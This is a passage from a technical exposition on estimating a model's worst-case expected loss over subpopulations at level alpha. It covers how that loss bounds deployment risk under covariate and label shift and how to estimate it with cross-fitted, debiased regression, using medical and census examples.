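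Free selection can also mislead a reviewer about the effect of testing. Within each age group, the loss is lower for patients who have had the test. But the freely selected subsample has more old patients, who get tested more often, so its testing rate is 60%, compared with 40% in the full data. A reviewer who compared these rates might wrongly conclude that the model fails where doctors order many tests. With age held fixed, the testing rate in the worst subsample falls to 10%, which correctly points to missing tests as the problem.

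The age distribution can shift even when age is left out of the selection variables. If h depends only on testing, the worst half of the data is a random selection of untested patients, with an expected loss of 0.233. Two thirds of them are young, compared with half in the full data. To keep the age distribution constant, h has to depend on age.

The calculation works as before, except that each value of Z has its own cut-off. In the example, the cut-off is 0.10 for the young and 0.20 for the old. In the dual form, the single number η becomes a function η(Z), and R is the average over Z of the worst-case expected loss at each value. R can't be higher than under free selection on the same variables, because any h that averages alpha within each age group also averages alpha overall.

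Subbaswamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation. They draw X₁ and X₂ from independent standard normal distributions and set the outcome to 1 if X₁ is greater than sin(2X₂). The model is a linear classifier, so its straight boundary cannot match the sine curve. They keep the worst 10% of the points, which under free selection are the misclassified points farthest from the model's boundary. Because the inputs determine the outcome, all misclassified points would have the same expected 0-1 loss. The simulation instead uses cross-entropy, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, so it still distinguishes the worst points.

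When Subbaswamy and colleagues let only the distribution of X₂ given X₁ change, the subsample must contain a tenth of the points at every value of X₁, including values above 1, where the outcome is always 1 and the classifier presumably makes few mistakes. The distribution of X₁ stays roughly the same in the subsample, whereas selection without this constraint changes it.

The same contrast appears with a real diagnostic model when the subsample contains 60% of the patients. If selection may depend freely on the covariates, the worst subsample has a substantially different age distribution from the full data. If only test ordering may shift, the age distribution does not change. An evaluator who wanted to study test ordering but used free selection would therefore measure, at least in part, the effect of a different patient population.

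An evaluator can also fix the overall frequency of the mutable variable. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), a stress test for models of physiological signals, reweights held-out records to change the association between outcome and source while keeping the overall frequencies of each. It compares three associations chosen beforehand (the one in the training data, none, and the reverse) rather than searching for the worst. In the example of young and old patients, fixing the overall testing rate at 40% as well as the age distribution would lower the worst-case loss from 0.27 to 0.23, because the only remaining way to raise the loss would be to move tests from old patients to young ones.

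### When the shift is a change of policy

The subsample behind the 0.27 consists of patients who went untested under the hospital's present policy. If its doctors ordered fewer tests, the untested patients might differ from these, so the hospital's loss might not be 0.27.

Subbaswamy and colleagues give conditions under which the causal reading is correct. They assume the data come from a structural causal model, in which an equation produces each variable from its direct causes and random noise. A change of policy replaces only the equation for W, here the test order. If no unobserved variable is a common cause of two variables in the data, and Z contains the direct causes of W, then a shift in W given Z amounts to replacing this one equation.

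Z may also contain other variables that come before W in the causal order, but it should not contain effects of W. For example, a hospital that orders fewer tests may treat fewer patients as a result, and if the evaluator holds treatment fixed, the evaluation leaves out this effect. In their sepsis experiment, Subbaswamy and colleagues hold demographics and disease status fixed and let test orders vary, so the subsamples differ in who gets a test but have the same proportion of patients with sepsis.

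An unrecorded cause can make the causal reading wrong even when the numbers are correct. Suppose 60% of the old patients are robust and 40% are frail, and the model's loss is 0.20 on the robust and 0.50 on the frail, with or without a test. Doctors test all the robust patients and none of the frail ones, but nobody records frailty. The recorded losses for old patients are then the same as in the table above, and holding age fixed still gives 0.44 for them. But if the hospital stopped testing old patients, their loss would stay at 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.32. The subsample reaches 0.44 only because it contains a larger share of frail patients, and changing who gets tested would not change that share among the hospital's old patients. If the hospital recorded frailty and the evaluator held it fixed too, the worst case for old patients would also be 0.32.

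Subbaswamy and colleagues extend their result to data with unobserved common causes. Z must then include every variable that a chain of such causes links to W, together with the direct causes of W and of those variables. The evaluator therefore needs a causal graph that shows where the unobserved causes act, and drawing it requires knowledge from outside the data. If the conditions fail, 0.27 is still the expected loss for a population with that mix of ages and tests and unchanged loss within each of the four groups, but it doesn't predict the effect of a new policy at the present hospital.

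A related problem arises when an evaluator has already observed a shift and wants to reproduce it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that predict churn (which users will leave a service) when the users' recorded activity changes. An evaluator cannot tell from the observed distribution alone whether the mix of users changed, the same users are behaving differently, or a fault called a join failure changed the activity values that reach the model.

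In these experiments, reweighting estimated the model's performance accurately when the population had changed, but had a much larger error than the baseline under a join failure. A second method, which altered the activity values and kept the outcomes, beat the baseline under a join failure. It did much worse than the baseline when users had really become less active, because less active users are more likely to leave and the method left the outcomes unchanged. Worst-case subsampling is a form of reweighting, so it is suited to changes in the mix of cases but can't simulate a fault that breaks the link between the recorded inputs and the outcome.

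### Groups that nobody named in advance

An evaluator could also list some groups, such as men, women and each age band, and report the loss in each. Li and colleagues argue against relying on such a list because the worst-off group often depends on a combination of variables. Their example is a model that predicts the square root of each patient's best dose of warfarin, a common blood thinner. When they split the patients by age and race together instead of by one variable at a time, the model's squared error varies significantly between the groups.

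Selecting on only one variable can miss high losses in groups defined by two. Suppose age and sex divide the data into four equal groups, and the loss is 0.10 for young men and old women and 0.30 for young women and old men. The average loss is then 0.20 for the young, the old, men and women. If the selection may depend only on age or only on sex, R is 0.20 at every alpha. If it may depend on both, R at alpha = 0.5 is 0.30, and the worst subsample consists of the young women and the old men. The evaluator has to name the two variables but doesn't have to specify which combinations of them have high loss.

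With many variables, there are very many possible combinations. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) chose 91 features, including more than 80 coexisting diseases, to test a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. Combinations of at most two feature values already gave 34,716 groups. The researchers first selected the worst subsample using all 91 features, then looked for simple descriptions of the patients in it. Nine of the 13 groups they reported are combinations of features, such as anemia together with a nonspecific lung disease, that an analysis of one feature at a time would have missed.

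For the warfarin models, Li and colleagues select on all the inputs, including demographic and genetic information. They call this extra conservative and justify it on the grounds that a dosing model needs to work for every patient. This choice does not reduce R to a function of the average loss, because the best dose still varies among patients with the same recorded inputs and the loss is a squared error.

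Selecting on the inputs can cover groups that the data do not record. Duchi and colleagues mention that US lenders may not ask loan applicants about race, except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination law. If a group makes up a share g(x) of the applicants with inputs x, then setting h = g gives a subsample with the same mix of inputs as the group. As long as the group makes up at least a fraction alpha of the data, the average of μ over that mix is at most R. This average is the group's expected loss if the model does equally well on members and non-members with the same inputs. If it does worse on members, their loss can exceed R, and the evaluator can detect this only with data on group membership.

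## How the level alpha bounds deployment risk

A regulator may be willing to assume that no kind of patient will be more than three times as common at any future hospital as in the evaluation data. Under covariate shift, R at alpha = 1/3 is then an upper bound on the deployment risk at every future hospital.

### The bound and its proof

Let X stand for the selection variables and w(x) for their density ratio. Suppose that the conditional expected loss μ(x) is the same under P and Q, and that w(x) is at most 1/α for every x. Then

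$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le R_\alpha.$$

For the proof, set h(x) = αw(x). This function is never negative, and it never exceeds 1 because w never exceeds 1/α. Its average over P is α, because the average of w over P is the total of all shares under Q, which is 1. So h is an admissible selection function at level α, and its average loss cannot exceed the maximum over all such functions:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\mu] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h\mu] \le R_\alpha.$$

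The new hospital's patients have the same mix as a subsample that the evaluator could have drawn from the evaluation data, so the model's expected loss on them is at most its expected loss on the worst subsample of that size.

The table applies this to the five kinds of case, with a new hospital where the difficult kinds are more common.

| Kind | μ | Evaluation data | New hospital | w | h = w/3 | Worst subsample at alpha = 1/3 |
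|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 1/6 | 0% |
| B | 0.10 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 2/9 | 10% |
| C | 0.20 | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 4/9 | 45% |
| D | 0.40 | 10% | 25% | 2.50 | 5/6 | 30% |
| E | 0.60 | 5% | 15% | 3.00 | 1 | 15% |

The largest ratio is 3, so alpha is 1/3. The worst third of the data has an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.31. The true risk at the hospital is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.26. The bound exceeds the true risk by 0.05 because the shares of C, D and E all triple in the worst subsample, while only E's share triples at the hospital.

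If the largest ratio of 3 is all that is known, 0.31 is the smallest valid bound, because a hospital with the mix in the last column also has a largest ratio of 3 and its risk is 0.31. The same holds at every level α. The worst subsample is a population whose density ratio h/α is at most 1/α, and its risk is R_α, so any bound below R_α would be too low for at least one hospital that the assumption allows.

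### Two other ways to state the limit

Li and colleagues describe a population Q as permitted if P is a mixture P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, for some share a of at least α and some other population Q′. In the example, one third of the evaluation data can match the new hospital's mix exactly. The remaining two thirds then consist of 50% A, 35% B, 12.5% C, 2.5% D and no E. A larger share is impossible because the first third already contains all of E.

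Subbaswamy and colleagues express the limit as a distance between distributions. The max-divergence is

$$D_\infty(Q\,\|\,P) = \log \sup_A \frac{Q(A)}{P(A)},$$

where A ranges over all events. If the density ratio is at most 1/α everywhere, no event can be more than 1/α times as probable under Q as under P, and the reverse is also true. The permitted populations therefore form a ball around P with radius log(1/α), which is log 3 ≈ 1.10 in the example. Any group that makes up 1% of the evaluation data, however oddly defined, can make up at most 3% of the patients at a permitted hospital.

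This distance is not symmetric. If the evaluator had tested the model at the new hospital and wanted to cover the original one, the largest ratio would be 40/20 = 2, for kind A, and alpha = 1/2 would be enough. A kind of case can disappear in deployment without breaking the limit, but Q is at an infinite distance if it includes a kind that the evaluation data lack.

The limit also matters only for cases with a high loss. Let η be the cut-off of the worst subsample. Then

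$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\mu-\eta)_+] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\mu-\eta)_+] = R_\alpha,$$

and the second inequality needs w ≤ 1/α only where μ is above η. Suppose a hospital has 90% A and 10% D. The ratio for A is 2.25, which breaks the limit of 2 at alpha = 0.5. But the cut-off there is 0.10 and A lies below it, so the bound of 0.24 still holds. The hospital's risk is only 0.085. An evaluator who worries that some assumed limit is too low can therefore concentrate on the kinds of case that the model handles badly.

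### Choosing alpha

One natural choice for alpha is the proportion of the data that belongs to the smallest group the evaluator wants to protect. In the warfarin data, Li and colleagues want good predictions for every race among patients aged 50 or older. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so they set alpha to 5%.

Setting alpha = 0.05 is a severe assumption about deployment, because it allows for a clinic that treats only the worst 5% of patients. If the evaluator expects that group to grow from 5% to 15% of patients, its share triples, so alpha = 1/3 covers the change as long as no other group grows by a larger factor. In the five-kind example, the bound is 0.60 at alpha = 0.05 and 0.31 at alpha = 1/3. Li and colleagues say the choice of alpha should also depend on the size of the dataset, since estimates from very small subsamples are unreliable.

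A known feature of the target site can also suggest a value for alpha. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a sepsis model with data from a hospital where 11% of patients received a certain lab test, compared with 23% at a second hospital. They held demographics and disease status fixed, reduced alpha step by step, and found that the testing rate in the worst subsample reached 23% at alpha = 0.39. They used this alpha to predict the lowest accuracy to expect at the second hospital.

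Alpha = 0.39 allows testing to become up to 2.56 times as common in each group of patients. If the rate in every group rose by the same factor, 23/11 = 2.1, alpha = 0.48 would be enough, so 0.39 leaves some margin. But the overall rate does not limit the ratio within each group. If doctors at the second hospital tested 10% of some group instead of 2%, the ratio there would be 5. The procedure also works only if the model does worse on tested patients. Otherwise the testing rate in the worst-case subsample would fall as alpha decreased and would never reach 23%.

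The ratio also depends on the number of selection variables, because small differences in many variables can add up to a severe shift. Suppose ten independent yes-or-no features each apply to 50% of the evaluation patients and 60% of the new hospital's patients. The ratio is at most 1.2 for any one feature, but it is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 for patients with all ten, so alpha has to be 0.16. Selecting on fewer variables reduces the largest ratio but requires a stronger assumption about the others.

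### The robustness threshold

An evaluator who cannot name a plausible limit can start from the highest acceptable loss instead. Li and colleagues define the robustness threshold as

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : R_\alpha \le \bar\ell\},$$

where ℓ̄ is the highest loss the evaluator would accept. On the risk curve, which plots R against alpha, this is the point where the curve crosses ℓ̄. A small value is good, because the model then stays acceptable even on small subpopulations. A value near 1 means that the model fails on some group containing most of the data.

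For the five kinds, R = 0.10 + 0.07/α when alpha is between 0.3 and 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.30, the threshold α* is 0.35, so the model is acceptable at every hospital where no kind of case is more than 1/0.35 ≈ 2.86 times as common as in the evaluation data. The threshold would be 0.5 for a tolerance of 0.24 and 0.2 for a tolerance of 0.40. For a tolerance of 0.60 or more, it is 0, because no kind of case has a loss above 0.60.

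The new hospital in the example has a largest ratio of 3, slightly above 2.86, and its bound of 0.31 is above the tolerance of 0.30. The deployment therefore fails the test, even though its true risk of 0.26 is acceptable. Such failures happen because the evaluator doesn't know Q. With a sample of the hospital's inputs, the evaluator could reweight the losses and get 0.26 directly.

An experiment with US census data suggests that the worst case over a general set of mixes can be far from any actual state. In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong describes tree-based models that were trained on a worst-case distribution found by robust training. Their accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but their overall accuracy in the target states dropped a lot. The method allowed a different set of shifts than R_α does, because it limited an average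 of the log ratio instead of its maximum, so the result does not measure how loose R_α is.

The threshold removes the need to choose alpha in advance, but someone still has to judge whether 2.86 is a safe limit for the hospitals in question. That question is easier to discuss when the result is extreme. In Namkoong's example from the study of treatment effects, a finding about Medicaid enrollment and visits to doctors' offices fails to hold over subpopulations that make up 80% of the participants. Such a finding is clearly fragile, even without a precise forecast of the next population.

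### Cases the evaluation data do not contain

If a share e of deployment cases is of kinds that never occur under P, the density ratio for them is infinite. We can still get a bound by separating them from the familiar cases. The deployment risk is (1 − e) times the expected loss on the familiar cases plus e times the expected loss on the new ones. If the familiar cases, taken as a population of their own, satisfy the conditions of the bound at level α, and the loss is never above B, then

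$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le (1-e)\,R_\alpha + eB.$$

Suppose 10% of the new hospital's patients are of an unseen kind F and the other 90% have the mix in the table. For 0-1 loss, B is 1 and the bound is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.379. This assumes the model is wrong on every F patient, because the evaluation data include none. An expert might have grounds to assume a lower error rate, for instance because F resembles C.

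The ratios have to be calculated from the familiar cases only. If E made up 15% of all patients at this hospital, it would make up 16.7% of the familiar ones. Its ratio would then be 3.33, so alpha would have to be 0.3 instead of 1/3.

The formula also gives the largest share of new cases that keeps the bound within a tolerance ℓ̄. When R_α is below ℓ̄, that share is (ℓ̄ − R_α)/(B − R_α). For the five kinds at alpha = 0.5, R_α is 0.24 and B is 1, so a tolerance of 0.30 allows 0.06/0.76, or about 8% new cases. Squared errors have no natural upper limit, so the evaluator has to get B from elsewhere, such as the range of doses that doctors would ever prescribe.

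*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) treats new and rare cases as a separate cause of performance loss. In Namkoong's account of the paper's employment-prediction experiment, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under performed worse on the general population, and the method attributed the loss to new cases such as older people. When the original data contained too many young people but also some older ones, the method attributed a substantial part of the loss to hard cases that had become more common. The bound applies only in this second situation.

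### Ratios without an upper limit

Continuous variables can have an unbounded ratio even though the evaluation data could in principle contain every value. Suppose a standardized blood measurement is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the evaluation data, and has the same spread but mean δ at the new hospital. The density ratio is

$$w(x) = \exp(\delta x - \delta^2/2),$$

which grows without limit as x increases. No positive alpha satisfies w ≤ 1/α for all x, however small δ is. A greater spread at the new hospital has the same effect, even if the means are equal.

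In practice, a small correction is often enough. For δ = 0.5 and alpha = 1/3, the ratio exceeds 3 only for measurements above 2.45, which occur in 2.6% of the new hospital's patients. Most of those patients are still within the limit, because the evaluation data contain 0.72% such patients and the limit allows three times that share. The excess is

$$e = \int \big(q(x) - p(x)/\alpha\big)_+\,dx \approx 0.026 - 3 \times 0.0072 \approx 0.004.$$

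If losses are never negative, the patients within the limit contribute at most R_α to the deployment risk and the excess contributes at most eB, so the deployment risk is at most R_α + eB. For 0-1 loss, this bound is less than half a percentage point above R_α.

A larger shift needs a smaller alpha. If the mean moves by a full standard deviation, the excess at alpha = 1/3 is 11%, which makes the bound much weaker. Lowering alpha to 0.1 reduces the excess to only about 1% but raises R. The limit matters only where the loss is above the cut-off, so no correction is needed if the model does well on patients with high measurements.

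### When the outcome changes given the inputs

So far μ has been the same at both hospitals. If it changes from μ_P to μ_Q, the deployment risk has an additional term:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_P(X)] + \mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q(X)-\mu_P(X)].$$

R_α still bounds the part with μ_P. The rest depends on outcomes at the new hospital, and the evaluation data contain no information about those. In the five-kind example, if the loss on every kind rises by 0.10, the true risk rises from 0.26 to 0.36, above the bound of 0.31. The bound would still hold for an increase of up to 0.05, but the evaluator cannot know that margin in advance.

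An unrecorded variable can cause such a change without any difference in biology or treatment. Suppose a model predicts "no disease" for all patients with a certain age and set of symptoms. Among these patients, 40% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers have the disease, but the records do not show who smokes. If 30% smoke at the original hospital, the error rate there is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. If 60% smoke at the new hospital, the error rate there is 0.28. All these patients look alike in the data, so R for this group is 0.19 at every alpha.

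If the hospital recorded smoking and the evaluator selected on it, the same difference would be a covariate shift. Smokers would be twice as common at the new hospital, so alpha would be 0.5. The worst half of the data would contain all the smokers and enough nonsmokers to fill the rest, with an expected loss of (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1)/0.5 = 0.28, which equals the true risk. The model does not have to use smoking as an input, because the selection variables only have to explain the differences in its loss.

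When a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, a shift in its distribution changes both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of the outcome given those inputs, even if every causal relationship stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes this general mechanism and says that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare.

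A change in disease prevalence has a similar effect. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones have a certain symptom. Then 31% of patients with the symptom are sick where prevalence is 10%, but 63% are where it is 30%. This kind of change, called label shift, violates the covariate shift assumption even though the disease presents the same way.

The bound can cover label shift if we select on the outcome alone, because the proof works for any selection variables as long as the expected loss given those variables stays the same. Suppose the model misses 30% of the sick and raises false alarms for 5% of the healthy. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the ratio for the sick is 3, and R at alpha = 1/3 is (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.2333 × 0.05)/0.3333 = 0.125, which is exactly the error rate after the shift.

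The alpha needed to cover a shift between Mount Sinai and the NIH depends heavily on which site supplies the evaluation data, because the pneumonia rate is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If prevalence were the only difference, an evaluation at Mount Sinai would cover the NIH at alpha = 0.67, since images without pneumonia are 1.5 times as common at the NIH. An evaluation at the NIH would need alpha = 0.035 to cover Mount Sinai, where images with pneumonia are 28.5 times as common.

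An evaluator who expects a small change of unknown origin can add a margin to R_α. If the chance of disease at given inputs differs by at most 0.05 between the hospitals, the error rate at those inputs also differs by at most 0.05, and R_α + 0.05 is a valid bound. The evaluator has to get the 0.05 from medical knowledge or from other sites.

### Separating the two kinds of shift afterwards

Once outcomes from the new site exist, an evaluator can measure how much of a drop in performance came from each kind of shift. Cai and colleagues compare the two sites on a shared distribution S, which gives weight to inputs that are common at both:

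$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

They need it because μ_P has no meaning for inputs that never occur under P, and μ_Q has none for inputs that never occur under Q. The change in expected loss is then the sum of three differences:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q-\mu_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q]\big).$$

Only the middle term involves a change in the loss on the same inputs. The outer two come from the change in the mix.

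In the earlier example with five kinds, if the loss on every kind is 0.10 higher at the new hospital, the average loss rises from 0.15 to 0.36, an increase of 0.21. The shared distribution S contains roughly 30% A, 27% B, 19% C, 16% D and 8% E, and with the original losses the model's average loss on it is 0.194. The move from P to S therefore accounts for 0.044 of the increase, the higher losses for 0.10, and the move from S to Q for 0.066.

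Other choices of S would divide the total somewhat differently. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice, and they advise against reading much into the division between the outer terms. Inputs that occur at only one site remain a problem for any such comparison. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that such inputs make the usual measure of change in Y given X ill-defined. It proposes a new measure, estimators for finite samples, and an error bound that combines covariate and concept shift.

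### How often real shifts are of this kind

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this decomposition to tabular US census and traffic data. For eight of the paper's cases, the table shows how much accuracy XGBoost, a tree-based model, lost and what share of that loss the paper attributes to a change in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs.

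| Prediction task | Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi data | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
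| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

They report a similar pattern for 169 pairs of source and target locations in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. Changes in outcomes given the covariates accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which such changes were the main cause. For most of these pairs, an evaluator relying on the bound would have wrongly assumed that outcomes given the covariates stayed the same.

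These figures do not measure how often the bound fails, because R_α may be high enough to cover the extra loss anyway. The count also leaves out pairs with smaller drops, where the division might be different, and it includes no hospitals. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be less common for images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to predict the outcome.

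The researchers suspect that missing variables explain the pattern in tabular data, and the Puerto Rico case supports this. The largest changes were among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Namkoong points out that these jobs require language skills and that the official languages of California and Puerto Rico differ. When the researchers added a language feature to the model, the accuracy drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. An evaluator who suspects that such a variable is missing should record it before the test, since selecting subsamples on it may turn part of the unknown term into a covariate shift that alpha can cover.

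The bound is well suited to the shift in the last row of the table. The researchers built this shift by drawing 80% of the source data from younger Californians and 20% from older ones, then reversing the proportions in the target. Older people are four times as common in the target, so alpha = 0.25 covers the change. The change in mix alone lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, which shows that covariate shift can be serious even though the distribution of outcomes given the inputs stays the same.

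In each of five widely used benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. Its error was only slightly higher than the error of the best model for the smaller group, which suggests that the relationship between inputs and outcome is largely the same in both groups. The bound therefore seems more trustworthy when the mix of people changes within one region than when the model is used in another state or country.

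A hospital can use inputs collected after deployment to check whether any density ratio exceeds 1/α, but it needs outcomes to check μ. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that tests for covariate shift assume the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is unchanged. Even a few outcomes may help, because Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set from the target site "goes a long way".

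## Estimating the alpha-worst expected loss from a finite sample

The examples so far took the conditional expected loss μ as given. Real evaluation data contain one loss for each patient, which shows whether the model was right or wrong but not its error rate for patients of that kind. With five kinds of patient and hundreds of each, the evaluator could estimate μ by averaging the losses within each kind. But if the selection variables include age, blood pressure and a dozen test results, hardly any two patients have the same values, so the evaluator has to use regression.

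### How an estimate of μ can mislead

If the estimate follows the individual losses too closely, R comes out too high. Suppose a model errs on 15% of every kind of patient, so R is 0.15 at every alpha. An evaluator who divides the patients into arbitrary groups of 20 and averages the worst fifth of the groups will get about 0.27, because some groups contain five or six errors by chance. Groups of 200 give about 0.185, and groups of 2,000 about 0.16. Selecting on the raw losses is the same as using groups of one, which gives 0.75.

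Heavy smoothing has the opposite effect. Many regression methods use regularization, a penalty that pulls predictions toward the average to keep them from fitting noise. Suppose the penalty moves the prediction for each of the five kinds halfway to the overall average of 0.15.

| Kind | Share of the data | μ | Smoothed estimate | Share of the worst subsample at alpha = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
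| A | 40% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0% |
| C | 15% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 25% |
| D | 10% | 0.40 | 0.275 | 50% |
| E | 5% | 0.60 | 0.375 | 25% |

With the smoothed values, the worst fifth has an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.175 + 0.5 × 0.275 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.275, far below the true 0.40. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that when the subsample is small, regularization can smooth over rare high-loss regions and so understate the worst-case loss.

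### The procedure

Li and colleagues estimate R in the following steps.

1. Split the evaluation data into K folds of equal size, for example ten folds of 1,000 patients.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other nine, fit a regression μ̂ that predicts the loss from the selection variables by minimizing the squared error. The function with the lowest expected squared error is μ itself, so any flexible method will do.
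3. On the same nine folds, find the cut-off q̂ that separates the highest fraction alpha of the predicted losses from the rest.
4. In the fold set aside, select the patients whose predicted loss is at or above q̂.
5. Compute the dual form on this fold with μ̂ in place of μ, which gives the average predicted loss in the worst part of the fold.
6. Add the residual correction, which is the total of observed minus predicted loss over the selected patients, divided by alpha times the size of the fold.
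7. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results.

For a fold I of m patients, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i\in I}(\hat\mu(X_i)-\eta)_+\Big\} + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i\in I}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu(X_i)\ge \hat q\}\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\big).$$

If the cut-off selects exactly a fraction alpha of the fold, the predicted losses cancel, and the estimate is the average *observed* loss of the selected patients. The regression is then used only to select those patients. In a fold of 1,000 at alpha = 0.2, the estimate is the error rate among the 200 patients with the highest predicted losses.

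Setting a fold aside is essential because a flexible regression fitted to the same patients could reproduce their losses exactly. The selected patients would then be the ones on whom the model happened to err, and the estimate would be 0.75 again. Rotating the folds, called cross-fitting, lets every patient contribute to the final average while their own loss is predicted by a regression fitted without them.

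The regression does not depend on alpha, so the same set of fits can be used for the whole risk curve. Patients with unknown outcomes can help estimate the cut-off because it depends only on the selection variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues used ten folds for their sepsis model, where the cut-off varies with the immutable variables. They estimated the cut-off by quantile regression, which predicts a quantile instead of an average.

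### Plug-in and debiased estimates

Stopping after step 5 gives the plug-in estimator, which simply puts μ̂ where μ should be. Li and colleagues used it in their original conference paper and added the correction in the expanded version. To first order, the plug-in's error is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(X)\,(\hat\mu(X)-\mu(X))\big],$$

the average error of the regression within the worst subsample. The residuals of the selected patients estimate the same quantity with the opposite sign, so adding them removes it. With the smoothed values in the table, the residuals average 0.025 for C, 0.125 for D and 0.225 for E. Weighted by their shares of the subsample, that comes to 0.125, and 0.275 + 0.125 = 0.40.

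Collecting more data does not make a confidence interval around the plug-in estimate reliable. Suppose the regression error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), as it may for a flexible method. With 64 times as many patients, the error falls to a quarter of its former size, but the width of an ordinary confidence interval falls to an eighth. The bias therefore grows relative to the width of the interval, which will eventually miss the true value.

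Li and colleagues still use the plug-in estimator for the robustness threshold, and use bisection to find where its risk curve crosses the tolerance. In the smoothed example with a tolerance of 0.30, this gives a threshold of 0.16, but the true threshold is 0.35. The evaluator would approve the model for hospitals where a kind of case is up to 6.25 times as common as in the evaluation data, when the correct limit is 2.86 times. Reading the threshold off the debiased risk curve seems safer.

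The correction cannot fix a wrong ranking. Suppose the regression ranks C and D in the wrong order, predicting 0.40 for C and 0.20 for D. At alpha = 0.2, this selects all the patients in C and E. The plug-in gives 0.45 and the correction subtracts 0.15, leaving 0.30. This is the true loss on C and E, but the worst subsample has a loss of 0.40. Since R is a maximum, a wrong ranking always lowers the debiased estimate.

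Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves this one-sidedness for a closely related problem, the average effect of a policy on the people it harms most. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the policy, so individual effects are unobserved, like μ here. In data from a French job-search program, a hypothetical switch from private to public counseling raised reemployment by 1.22 percentage points on average. Yet Kallus found, at 90% confidence, a group of about 56% of job seekers for whom the average effect was negative. Using only four covariates, he detected no significant risk.

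In that setting the one-sided error is reassuring, since harm in an imperfectly chosen group is still real. In a safety test, a high estimate of R is evidence of a real weakness, apart from sampling error, but a low estimate may only mean that the regression failed to find where the model is weak. The estimate may then be below the deployment risk that R is supposed to bound.

### When the confidence interval is valid

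Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the debiased estimate is approximately normal around R with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is the same rate as for a simple average, even though the regression may converge more slowly. The 95% interval is R̂ ± 1.96σ̂/√n, where

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\mathrm{Var}\big((\hat\mu-\hat q)_+\big) + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu\ge\hat q\}(\ell-\hat\mu)\big).$$

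Part of this variance comes from how many difficult patients the sample happens to contain, and the rest comes from chance variation in the losses of the selected patients.

The main condition is that the largest error of μ̂ at any value of the selection variables shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). The estimated cut-off must be equally accurate, and μ must have a positive density at the cut-off, which excludes gaps and lumps there. The losses must also have bounded variance.

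The exponent arises because a regression error affects the estimate only by putting patients on the wrong side of the cut-off. If μ̂ is off by at most δ, the misplaced patients have a μ close to the cut-off, so each misplacement changes the loss by an amount of order δ. The total error is the share of misplaced patients times δ, and it has to be smaller than 1/√n. The proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues bounds this share at order n^(−1/6), and n^(−1/6) × n^(−1/3) = n^(−1/2). If the density near the cut-off is finite, the share is itself of order δ, so the total error is of order δ². A rate faster than n^(−1/4) is then enough, as in Kallus's theorem.

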